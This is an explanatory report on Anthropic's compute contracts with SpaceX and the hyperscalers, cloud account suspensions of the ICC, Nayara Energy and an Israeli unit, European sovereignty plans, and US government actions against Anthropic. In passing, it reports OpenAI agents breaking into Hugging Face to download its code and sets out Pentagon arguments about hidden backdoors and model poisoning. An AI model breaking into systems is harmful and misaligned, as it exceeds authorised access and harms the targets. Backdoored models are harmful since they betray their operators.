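On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic's tie up with Elon Musk paves way for space data centers*). It needed the GPUs mainly for inference. Paying customers had been running into usage limits, and the capacity Anthropic had ordered from Amazon and Google was not arriving fast enough. Expecting the new chips, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, and stopped tightening them at peak times.

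SpaceX may have been able to spare Colossus 1 because it was poorly suited to training Grok. The data centre contains several types of GPU, which makes it inefficient for training a single large model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. SpaceX was moving its own training to a newer site, Colossus II.

On 20 May Anthropic expanded the deal to include part of Colossus II. SpaceX disclosed the price the same day in the papers for its stock-market listing. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026 while the machines came into service. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 1 June, gives the total as about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites.

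Thirty-six months at $1.25 billion a month comes to $45 billion, and headlines such as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) used roughly that figure. But much less of it was certain, because the first version of the filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, already allowed either party to terminate on 90 days' notice. Musk then described the deal on X as "a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day cancellation notice thereafter", in a post reproduced in Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*.

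Read literally, that would mean a firm commitment of nine months, made up of 180 days plus the notice period. The June amendment suggests six months, because it allowed either side to give notice after the first three. Six months at the full price would cost $7.5 billion, a sixth of the headline sum, but the firm commitment was lower because the fee was reduced at the start.

According to The Tech Portal, Musk said SpaceX itself had asked for the short term so that it could take the machines back if its own needs rose sharply. SpaceX told investors that the arrangement let it earn money from the capacity while keeping the option to move it to its own projects.

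### The expansion and its exit terms

The original six months would have ended in November, but by then the two companies had signed several larger agreements, which Anthropic disclosed in late October in the prospectus for its own share sale. Anthropic could spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX through 2029, and expected its payments to reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity.

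According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), neither side can cancel Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX during their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can end each contract with 90 days' notice, so the earliest end dates are around late April and late June 2027. Anthropic left these terms unchanged when it amended the prospectus on 10 November.

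The $120.5 billion is therefore a maximum. At the full $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would owe about $22 billion for the seven months from December to the end of June, less than a fifth of that total. The amount it is committed to pay is lower still, because one of the contracts could end two months earlier.

On 11 November, a summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts circulated on X, with the claim that the lease would not continue beyond mid-2027. Neither company confirmed it. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. There were no reports that either side had given notice.

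### What 90 days allows

Ninety days' notice is far too short for Anthropic to build a replacement. SpaceX cites an industry benchmark of about two years to bring a 100-megawatt data centre into service on a new site, and Colossus 1 alone has more than 300 megawatts. SpaceX builds unusually fast, and it had the first cluster of Colossus running in 122 days, inside an existing factory, and the first cluster of Colossus II in 91 days. If Anthropic started on the day it received notice and matched the 91 days, the fastest time SpaceX has reported, it would finish one day late and have only the first part of a site. In November Musk gave more typical build times of eight or nine months for SpaceX and two and a half years for its competitors.

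Anthropic would therefore have to find machines that already existed or were nearly ready. The amount of compute it would need has grown quickly. In the second quarter of 2026 it spent $5.6 billion on compute from all suppliers, about $1.9 billion a month. From December, the SpaceX rent alone would be well above that monthly average.

Claude would keep running if Anthropic lost the lease, because Anthropic keeps ownership of its models under the agreements and also runs them on other companies' machines. Anthropic would probably have to bring back the tight usage limits of early 2026 or move chips from research to serving customers. SpaceX can reduce how much Claude is available and to how many people, which is a serious commercial threat, but it can stop inference only in its own data centres.

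### The reported "humanity clause"

In May, NDTV's *Musk Once Slammed Anthropic As A Threat to Civilisation* (2026) reported that the contract allegedly lets SpaceX reclaim the capacity if Claude "engages in actions that harm humanity". Musk had spent time with Anthropic's senior staff before the deal and wrote afterwards that none of them had "set off my evil detector".

Neither SpaceX's summary of the agreements in its June filing nor Infobae's account of the exit terms in Anthropic's prospectus mentions such a right. The only exit SpaceX described was the 90 days' notice. The clause may still exist, because summaries can omit details, but NDTV presented it only as an allegation.

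Once the firm periods end, SpaceX can cancel for any reason with 90 days' notice, so a right to cancel over harm, if it exists, would add something only if it applied sooner or without the 90 days' notice. Faster cancellation would also matter for safety. OpenAI's agents needed about three days in July to break into Hugging Face and download its code, and a landlord that had to give 90 days' notice could not stop a similar incident by cancelling the lease.

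An immediate right to reclaim the machines would be quicker, but it would leave the judgement to a competitor. In February Musk had called Claude "misanthropic and evil" and accused it of bias against several groups, so he might define harm to humanity quite broadly. Even if a cut-off were justified, Claude would still run at Anthropic's other sites.

Musk has since tried to reassure Anthropic. In May he promised the company a "reasonable off-ramp" if the lease ended. On 9 July, a day after SpaceX released Grok 4.5, he responded to speculation that SpaceX might evict Anthropic. He wrote that he would never cut the company off "in a way that hurt them badly", according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is 'Clear AI Leader'*. He said his companies had helped competitors before by opening up patents and car chargers and by launching competitors' satellites on fair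 terms.

The record Musk cites is relevant, and he had a financial reason to keep his word. But a post on X protects Anthropic much less than a longer notice period would. Musk controls a majority of the votes at SpaceX, so he could change his mind without persuading other shareholders. He also made no promise about the price.

### Cancelling to raise the price

The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued on the *All-In* podcast on 8 November that SpaceX could use the exit clause to cancel the lease, then offer Anthropic the same capacity at two to three times the price. If data centres were scarce by then, Anthropic would have little choice but to pay. He expected scarcity because newly elected Democratic governors might withdraw tax incentives and slow construction. The governor-elect of Texas had campaigned for a moratorium on approving new data centres.

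In a post quoted in Teslarati's *SpaceX's Anthropic deal has a catch, and Elon Musk just addressed it*, Musk replied, "It works both ways, of course." He wrote that if compute became plentiful and cheap, SpaceX's revenue would fall, and neither party could complain. Anthropic could then leave, or threaten to leave unless SpaceX lowered the rent.

Both men are describing the same feature of the contract. Its notice period is so short that the price can't stay far above or below the market rate for long. *Anleger der SpaceX-Aktie besorgt*, a German article on the company's shares, reports that Musk told investors in October that SpaceX rents out compute at more or less the spot price. Repricing after a cancellation would fit that approach.

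Palihapitiya's figures look too high, though. Twice the December rent would be $6.2 billion a month, and three times would be $9.3 billion. Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, or $5.6 billion a month. Anthropic could pay such a rent for a while, because its sales were growing by about 45 per cent a quarter and it had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But it would more likely keep only the capacity that earned enough to cover the new price. A smaller increase would be easier to impose, and an extra 20 per cent would cost Anthropic more than $7 billion a year.

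SpaceX also has a lot to lose. It reported that one unnamed customer provided 34.5 per cent of its third-quarter revenue. Infobae's *Anthropic ya es el mayor cliente de SpaceX* (2026) says a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the customer was Anthropic. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) puts total revenue for the quarter at $14.58 billion, so Anthropic's share was about $5 billion. That is about two-thirds of the $7.56 billion that Business Today's *SpaceX's AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* gives for SpaceX's whole AI division.

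SpaceX needs the money for construction. In the first nine months of 2026, it invested $48.1 billion in physical assets, while its operations brought in $13.1 billion in cash. It planned to spend another $35 billion to $40 billion in the last quarter. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has been setting aside some of SpaceX's own AI projects, such as the image generator Grok Imagine, while Anthropic and Google pay billions for the same kind of chips. For now, SpaceX seems to earn more by renting out the machines than it could by using them itself.

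SpaceX's reliance on Anthropic's rent protects Anthropic only while SpaceX would struggle to find another tenant. In the shortage that Palihapitiya expects, other developers would want the chips, and SpaceX already rents to Google and to Reflection AI, a smaller developer. If compute were plentiful, SpaceX would badly want to keep Anthropic, but Anthropic would hardly need the protection because it could find chips elsewhere. Musk is right that the clause exposes both companies, but SpaceX would mainly lose money in a glut, while Anthropic could lose customers it was unable to serve in a shortage.

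### The other suppliers

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are longer than its SpaceX lease and much harder to leave. The terms below come from Infobae and from CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, which carries a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus. The monthly figure for each of these three companies is the total divided by the number of months, and actual payments may start lower and rise later.

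| Supplier | Total | Period | Per month | How the contract can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 | $3.1 billion at full capacity | Either side can give 90 days' notice after January or March 2027 |
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $1.3 billion | Mostly non-cancellable, except for a serious breach left uncorrected |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $0.9 billion | Mostly non-cancellable, except for a serious breach left uncorrected |
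| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | $0.4 billion | Only if Microsoft commits a material breach and does not correct it |

At full capacity, the SpaceX rent is higher than the three other monthly averages combined. SpaceX may still not supply most of Anthropic's compute, because Anthropic can buy more from the hyperscalers than it has committed to. But SpaceX is one of Anthropic's largest sources of chips, and the one it could lose most quickly.

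Non-cancellable contracts partly protect the customer, because they make it harder for a supplier to withdraw, but much of what Anthropic disclosed concerns its own duty to pay. If it spends less than it promised with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. About 80 per cent of the $518 billion it then planned to spend was non-cancellable or payable whether or not it used the capacity. A duty to pay does not guarantee that a data centre opens on time. The SpaceX lease gives Anthropic less security of supply but lets it stop paying if demand for Claude falls, which none of the three hyperscaler contracts allows.

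These suppliers have conflicts of interest too. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three hyperscalers sell it compute, offer Claude to their own customers and develop competing models. Anthropic warned investors that the resulting incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its interests. It also warned that third parties could curtail, reprice or terminate its access to compute, which could damage its business. Observer's *Dario Amodei's $518 Billion Bet Gives AI's Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) makes a similar point but adds that the suppliers take risks too, because they must build or buy the capacity they have promised. Google and Amazon would also reduce the value of their investments if they cut Anthropic off. SpaceX's description of the lease does not mention a stake in Anthropic.

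Having several suppliers helps only if Anthropic can move work between them, which is difficult because their chips differ. Amazon designs its own Trainium chips and Google designs its own TPUs, while SpaceX uses Nvidia's chips. Anthropic has written software that distributes its work across all of these and AMD's chips, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. That should make it easier to move users off a site it was about to lose, provided that the other sites had room.

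Anthropic has also signed deals with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, for up to $86 billion of Nvidia capacity into the 2030s. It is starting to arrange its own data centres under a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners supply the land, power and daily operation, and Anthropic leases the capacity from them. Anthropic says the plan is meant to make it less dependent on suppliers that compete with it.

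Much of the equipment will come through Broadcom, a chip company that doesn't sell a rival to Claude. Anthropic's Broadcom-related leases came to about $161 billion in the draft prospectus, and neither side can cancel them except after a default. But Broadcom also helps design and produce Google's TPUs, so Anthropic may still depend on Google's technology in buildings that Google doesn't run.

Banks and investors are funding a company that will buy Broadcom hardware and lease it to Anthropic under a $63 billion deal announced in October, with deliveries expected from 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. SpaceX can give notice on its first contract from January 2027. If it did so immediately, Anthropic would have until about the end of April to replace the chips, and might have received only a small part of the Broadcom equipment by then.

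## Microsoft's account suspensions and Europe's response

SpaceX would have to give Anthropic 90 days' notice before taking its chips back, but a cloud company can cut off a customer much faster. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended the accounts of Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, which says it had no warning. The International Criminal Court (ICC) and a unit of the Israeli military also had public disputes with Microsoft that year. Only the Israeli case involved AI services. The other two concerned e-mail and office software, but customers reach AI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, through similar accounts.

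### The prosecutor's e-mail

On 6 February 2025, President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on people involved in International Criminal Court (ICC) cases against Americans or citizens of US allies such as Israel. A week later, the US Treasury announced that it had added the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, to its sanctions list, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Recent news from Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025). Khan had sought an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies may not provide services to anyone on the list and risk fines or prosecution if they do, as IO+'s *How U.S. sanctions are luring Europe into a digital trap* (2026) explains.

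In May, ICC staff told AP that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (report reproduced on the Italian mailing list Nexa, 2025). Microsoft replied that it had never ceased or suspended its services to the court. It said it had been in touch with the ICC since February, throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official", a phrase that leaves out who disconnected him.

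According to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told British MPs in February 2026 that the ICC had made the decision about Khan's account and could switch its own users on and off, just as Parliament's IT department can. One MP objected that Khan had no reason to give up his account until the sanctions came. Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and repeated its original statement, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

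It is therefore still unclear who closed the account. Either way, the reason was US law, because Microsoft would have been serving a sanctioned person if it had kept the account open. The account was closed sometime in the three months between the sanctions listing and AP's report, so the court had at least some time to prepare.

By the end of October 2025, the ICC had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, according to heise online's *International Criminal Court Kicks Out Microsoft*. A company owned by the German government develops openDesk. The court had switched by September 2026, when its deputy prosecutor, Nazhat Shameem Khan, described the work as building a "buffer" against further sanctions. It had also paid staff months in advance in case the sanctions disrupted its payroll, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met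 Microsoft* (2026).

The United States put the International Criminal Court (ICC) itself on its sanctions list on 9 October 2026. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* describes several licences that the United States also issued to let some dealings continue. One, which has no end date, lets American companies keep supplying the ICC with internet services, business software, data storage and related cloud services, but not judges and prosecutors whom the United States has sanctioned individually. A broader licence, which covers rent, salaries and most other routine business, expires on 7 April 2027.

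Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown University, thinks Washington wrote the technology licence to avoid giving Europeans another reason to leave American suppliers (Cybernews, *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*).

The court may want American AI as well. In August 2026 it invited companies to express interest in supplying frontier models through a gateway, according to the ICC's *AI model access of frontier models via an AI Gateway / Router Platform* (2026). A gateway passes requests to models from different developers, so the court could change models without changing its own software. But the technology licence leaves US export controls in place, and the US government used such controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models. The ICC could lose an American model in the same way, even with its cloud services protected.

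### Nayara Energy

On 18 July 2025 the EU added the refiner Nayara to its Russia sanctions because Rosneft, the Russian oil company, owns 49 per cent of it. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara, and staff lost Outlook e-mail and Teams messaging. Nayara said it could not reach its own data despite having paid for its licences in full (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025). The company used Rediff, an Indian e-mail provider, as a stopgap.

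Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court for breach of contract, arguing that Microsoft had relied on a "unilateral interpretation" of EU sanctions, according to WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025). The court issued a notice on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. Nayara had therefore been without them for at most 12 days.

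The court then closed the case, leaving Nayara free to return if the problem recurred. Nayara described this as a decision in its favour. But because Microsoft had already restored the service, the case did not settle whether it had been entitled to suspend it. Microsoft said only that it was committed to its customers in India and was still in talks with the EU, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*.

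The refinery cut production that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. Microsoft's suspension disrupted Nayara's offices, but nobody seems to have reported that it stopped the plant.

In this case, an American company cut off an Indian one because of European law, though European politicians mostly worry about orders from Washington. Any government that can penalize a cloud company can affect that company's customers in other countries, even those it has no authority over.

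### The Israeli military unit

Microsoft acted against Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, without any government telling it to. On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft had already reviewed its work for the Israeli military after complaints from employees and others, and had found no evidence that its technology had been used to target or harm people. The new allegations were more precise, so it opened another review.

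On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some of the unit's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) based the decision on the company's terms of service, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He did not name the AI services. AP had earlier found that the Israeli military was using large amounts of AI translation, according to Manila Bulletin's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), but that finding covered the whole military, not just the unit.

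Microsoft confirmed only parts of the newspaper's account. Because of its privacy commitments, it searched its own financial records, documents and messages rather than the customer's files. It found evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had been using AI services and Azure storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that *The Guardian* had sources with information that Microsoft could not access. A cloud company may therefore need outsiders to tell it how a customer is using its services.

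The suspension came seven weeks after the article, which gave the unit time to prepare, and it appears the unit moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication. Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to an excerpt of the report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military commented. Microsoft withdrew its storage and AI from one unit but kept providing cybersecurity services to Israel, and it could not stop the surveillance if another company was willing to host it.

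### What happens when an account closes

Cloud contracts usually let the provider suspend a customer who breaks the terms of use, fails to pay, endangers other customers or exposes the provider to legal liability. Amazon's standard customer agreement has long allowed it to give notice and suspend the customer at the same time. Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms.

A full suspension normally stops the customer's rented machines. Any training run on them halts, and the customer loses any progress not yet saved to storage. Stored files usually survive for a while, though the customer may be unable to reach them. After a customer cancels an Azure subscription, for example, Microsoft generally waits 30 to 90 days before deleting the data. An AI developer that kept its only copy of a model's weights with the same provider would lose access to the chips and the weights at the same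 time.

Keeping data in Europe does not prevent Microsoft from suspending accounts there. Milward told MPs that the company's British infrastructure was "not on wheels", meaning that the data centres would stay in the country. But US sanctions apply to American companies wherever their machines are, and Microsoft can disable an account remotely. The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, also requires American providers to hand over data they control when they receive a valid legal order, even if the data is stored abroad. Customers can keep this data private by encrypting it and holding the keys themselves, as Milward suggested, but the provider can still cut off their service.

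Milward's broader defence was commercial. He said Microsoft would not have a business for very long if it "started willingly cutting off our customers", and that the United States has an interest in protecting one of its main exports. This is a good reason to expect Microsoft to be careful when the decision is its own, but it is much less reassuring about government orders, which Microsoft may have to obey unwillingly. Charlie Maynard, one of the MPs, argued that the US government has "a much bigger stick" over Microsoft than anyone else.

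### Europe after June 2026

The June order against Anthropic extended these worries to AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that AI had become critical infrastructure and that whoever controls other people's infrastructure can unplug it. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes similar reactions from Finland, Germany and Britain. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #3* (Information Matters) points out that British organisations had no notice of the order and nowhere in Britain to appeal.

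Europe has few ready alternatives. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold about 70 per cent of its cloud market. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China control roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. France's Mistral is the EU's most credible developer of advanced models, but its models were still behind the American ones in June.

The European Commission had proposed a Tech Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the order. One of its two main laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act, is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The other, Chips Act 2.0, covers semiconductors. The Commission wants the package to bring in about €422 billion of investment over a decade but has not settled where the money will come from. Both laws need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

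Nolan reports that only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control, and the rest would be open to all suppliers. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who founded the Eurostack campaign for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure. In July the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, reportedly told diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch" and against Europe's sovereignty plans.

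Even with money and political support, new capacity would take years. The property firm CBRE found that limited power, weak grid connections and local opposition were holding back data centres in London and Frankfurt. Britain has been looking for a broker to assemble computing capacity for its researchers, under a contract worth about £214 million before tax. Much of that capacity would come from the same American cloud providers, so the contract may get Britain better terms but would leave the machines within the US government's reach.

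### What the remedies would prevent

European customers could lose service because of a foreign order, a decision by the provider itself or a technical failure. The available measures address different parts of this risk.

| Remedy | Foreign order | Provider's own decision | Outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| European "sovereign" cloud from a US company | The company can contest the order, but must obey if it loses | Little protection beyond the contract | Helps if it runs separately from the main cloud |
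| Machines that can run disconnected | Work continues for a time | Work continues for a time | Protects against failures elsewhere |
| European cloud company | Avoids orders that bind only US companies | The new provider can still suspend | No protection without a second host |
| Easier switching under the EU Data Act | Helps only with enough warning | Helps only with enough warning | Helps only if the customer has already set up a second host |
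| EU Blocking Statute | Forbids European suppliers to comply with listed sanctions | No effect | No effect |

American companies have adapted their services to keep European customers. Amazon opened a separate European cloud in Germany in January 2026. Milward said that Microsoft was writing legal commitments into its contracts, including a willingness to defend government customers in US courts, and had created a new oversight structure within the EU. Microsoft also sells Azure Local, which can run some workloads for a time without a connection to the company. Of these measures, only Azure Local's ability to run disconnected would help much against a sudden order, because a company may comply long before any court can rule, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its models on the day the June order arrived.

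A sovereign cloud can also depend on AI from outside it. Milward said Azure offered around 10,000 AI services, about 1,800 of them available from Britain, so customers who want the others must use data centres abroad. Microsoft promises to keep EU customers' data within a set boundary, but has disclosed that Anthropic's part in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office work, falls outside that boundary. An office could therefore lose access to its assistant even if it kept all its documents in Frankfurt.

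The Data Act, in force for cloud customers since September 2025, makes it easier to leave a provider. A contract can require at most two months' notice, and the provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching. These rules help a customer facing a price rise or worried about future sanctions, but they would have been far too slow for a company in Nayara's position. They also don't guarantee that another provider will have enough AI chips available.

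The ICC's move to openDesk shows that a determined customer can replace American office software in about a year, but leaving American suppliers altogether is much harder. At the start of 2025, more than 90 per cent of the court's work relied directly or indirectly on US companies. James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher interviewed in the Asser Institute's *[Explainer] US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), considers a complete break nearly impossible. He also expects the sanctions to deter European companies, because the United States can sanction foreign firms that support anyone on its list.

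In August 2026, the US State Department designated Autistici/Inventati, a small Italian hosting group, as a terrorist organisation, accusing it of providing infrastructure for violent far-left groups. Although Italy had made no such designation, the group lost its PayPal account, its internet domain and its account at an Italian bank, and it announced its closure days later. European ownership did not protect it, because it still needed other companies that were unwilling or unable to deal with it.

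The Blocking Statute, a 1996 EU regulation meant for such cases, forbids companies in the EU to comply with foreign sanctions that appear on an official list. Belgium has called for EU blocking measures in response to the US sanctions on the ICC. If the EU added these sanctions to the list, a supplier in the EU that dropped the court to comply with them would be breaking EU law. But a supplier that kept serving the court could still lose access to American banks and technology, so some might drop it anyway.

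Even a fully European cloud would still depend on American models and chips. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, argues that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models instead of trying to match the largest American ones. Smaller models would need less electricity and smaller data centres. They would probably still run on American-designed chips, but that dependence is less immediate. An operator cut off from new chips would have trouble expanding or replacing worn-out hardware, whereas a customer renting access to an American model can lose it the same day.

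## Two US government actions against Anthropic

The US government took two actions against Anthropic in 2026. In February and March, the president and the Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War) set out to remove Claude from the government's own systems and from military contractors' work. That campaign lasted for months but hardly affected anyone else's access to Claude. On 12 June, within hours of a Commerce Department letter about exports, all of Anthropic's customers, including Americans, lost access to two of its models.

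### The dispute over permitted uses

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The terms of use allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and could not see how the Pentagon used the models. These facts come from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the government's actions.

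In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, called these concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department.

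At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger, while the second treated it as essential to national security.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on X. He added that no company doing business with the US military could "conduct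 any commercial activity with Anthropic".

The agencies acted quickly. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the Department of Homeland Security configured its firewalls to block staff from using Anthropic's tools. The nuclear weapons agency told its teams to pause any work that used Claude.

### What the designation meant for Claude's hosts

Read literally, Hegseth's announcement threatened Anthropic's supply of computing power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell services to the US military, so they would have had to stop either selling to the military or doing business with Anthropic, which includes renting it machines.

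Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning all commercial activity with Anthropic, as the government conceded in court. The formal designations he issued on 3 March relied on two statutes that gave him much less power. Section 3252 of title 10 lets him exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or for commanding troops. It does not let him exclude a company from other agencies' work, or stop every defence contractor from dealing with it. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, supported a ban on Claude in the Pentagon's systems and in contractors' work for the Pentagon.

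Government lawyers also said that the measures would not stop contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The D.C. Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, noted in April that the Pentagon had not prohibited this. A cloud company could therefore keep hosting Claude for businesses and the public while excluding it from what the company sold to the military.

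Anthropic does not seem to have lost any hosting because of the designation. All three companies were offering its newest model in June, and the long supply contracts with Google and Amazon began in April and May.

The threat was still serious for a time, because Hegseth never withdrew the wider ban. The government's lawyers refused to agree to an injunction against it, so the court imposed one on 26 March. Judge Lin observed that the Pentagon could enforce the ban without any statute, by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. A cloud company with valuable military contracts would have to consider that risk, whatever its lawyers thought of the announcement.

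Some customers pulled back. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model on a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to the Pentagon. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars if they took full effect.

### Whether Anthropic could disable Claude

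The Pentagon set out its case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden "backdoors". On 17 March he told the court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

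Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not do this, and the government did not rebut it. Once the company hands a finished model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or read what users type. Claude Gov includes software that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the software cannot block anything. Updating the model requires installing a whole new one, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test first.

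Anthropic can immediately cut off a customer of its ordinary commercial service. The Pentagon had avoided this by having the model run on machines that Anthropic did not control. Other large customers that fear a sudden cut-off could ask for the same arrangement, although few have the Pentagon's bargaining power.

The government changed its argument within a week. Michael's next statement to the court, on 24 March, left out the warning about a shutdown and discussed only updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". They now feared "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly build unwanted behaviour into a future version before delivering it.

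This danger is harder to rule out, because nobody can read a model's weights and predict everything it will do. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao of the appeals court said at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded that every developer's models are unpredictable in this way. The Pentagon also decides when to install a new version, so it could keep the old one if it distrusted the replacement. It had audited Anthropic's existing technology for tampering and did not claim to have found any.

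The Pentagon's actions are hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. It ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days, which left the model in military systems for months during an active conflict. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael e-mailed Amodei about a new contract: "I think we are very close here."

### What the courts decided

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because each statute has its own route for appeals. It won in California on 27 August and lost in Washington on 25 September.

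| Measure | Whom it affected | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's order | All federal agencies | California court ruled it unlawful retaliation and barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Every company that does business with the US military | California court struck it down |
| Designation under section 3252 | Suppliers to the Pentagon's national security systems | California court set it aside |
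| Designation under the Supply Chain Security Act | The Pentagon and contractors working for it | Appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The rulings differ partly because the statutes differ. Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Judge Lin found that this meant covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly about contract terms. The Supply Chain Security Act is broader, applying to "any person" who may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that two of the three appeals judges took "manipulate" to include training Claude to refuse certain tasks, even when done with good intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in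 ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The courts also disagreed about the government's motives. Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The two restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude and gave the company security clearance, and nobody had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The appeals court thought the contract dispute was the cause, since the Pentagon had tolerated years of Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety. Judge Lin's account fits the February announcements better, because a failed negotiation explains why a customer would stop buying but not why it would try to stop thousands of other companies from buying too.

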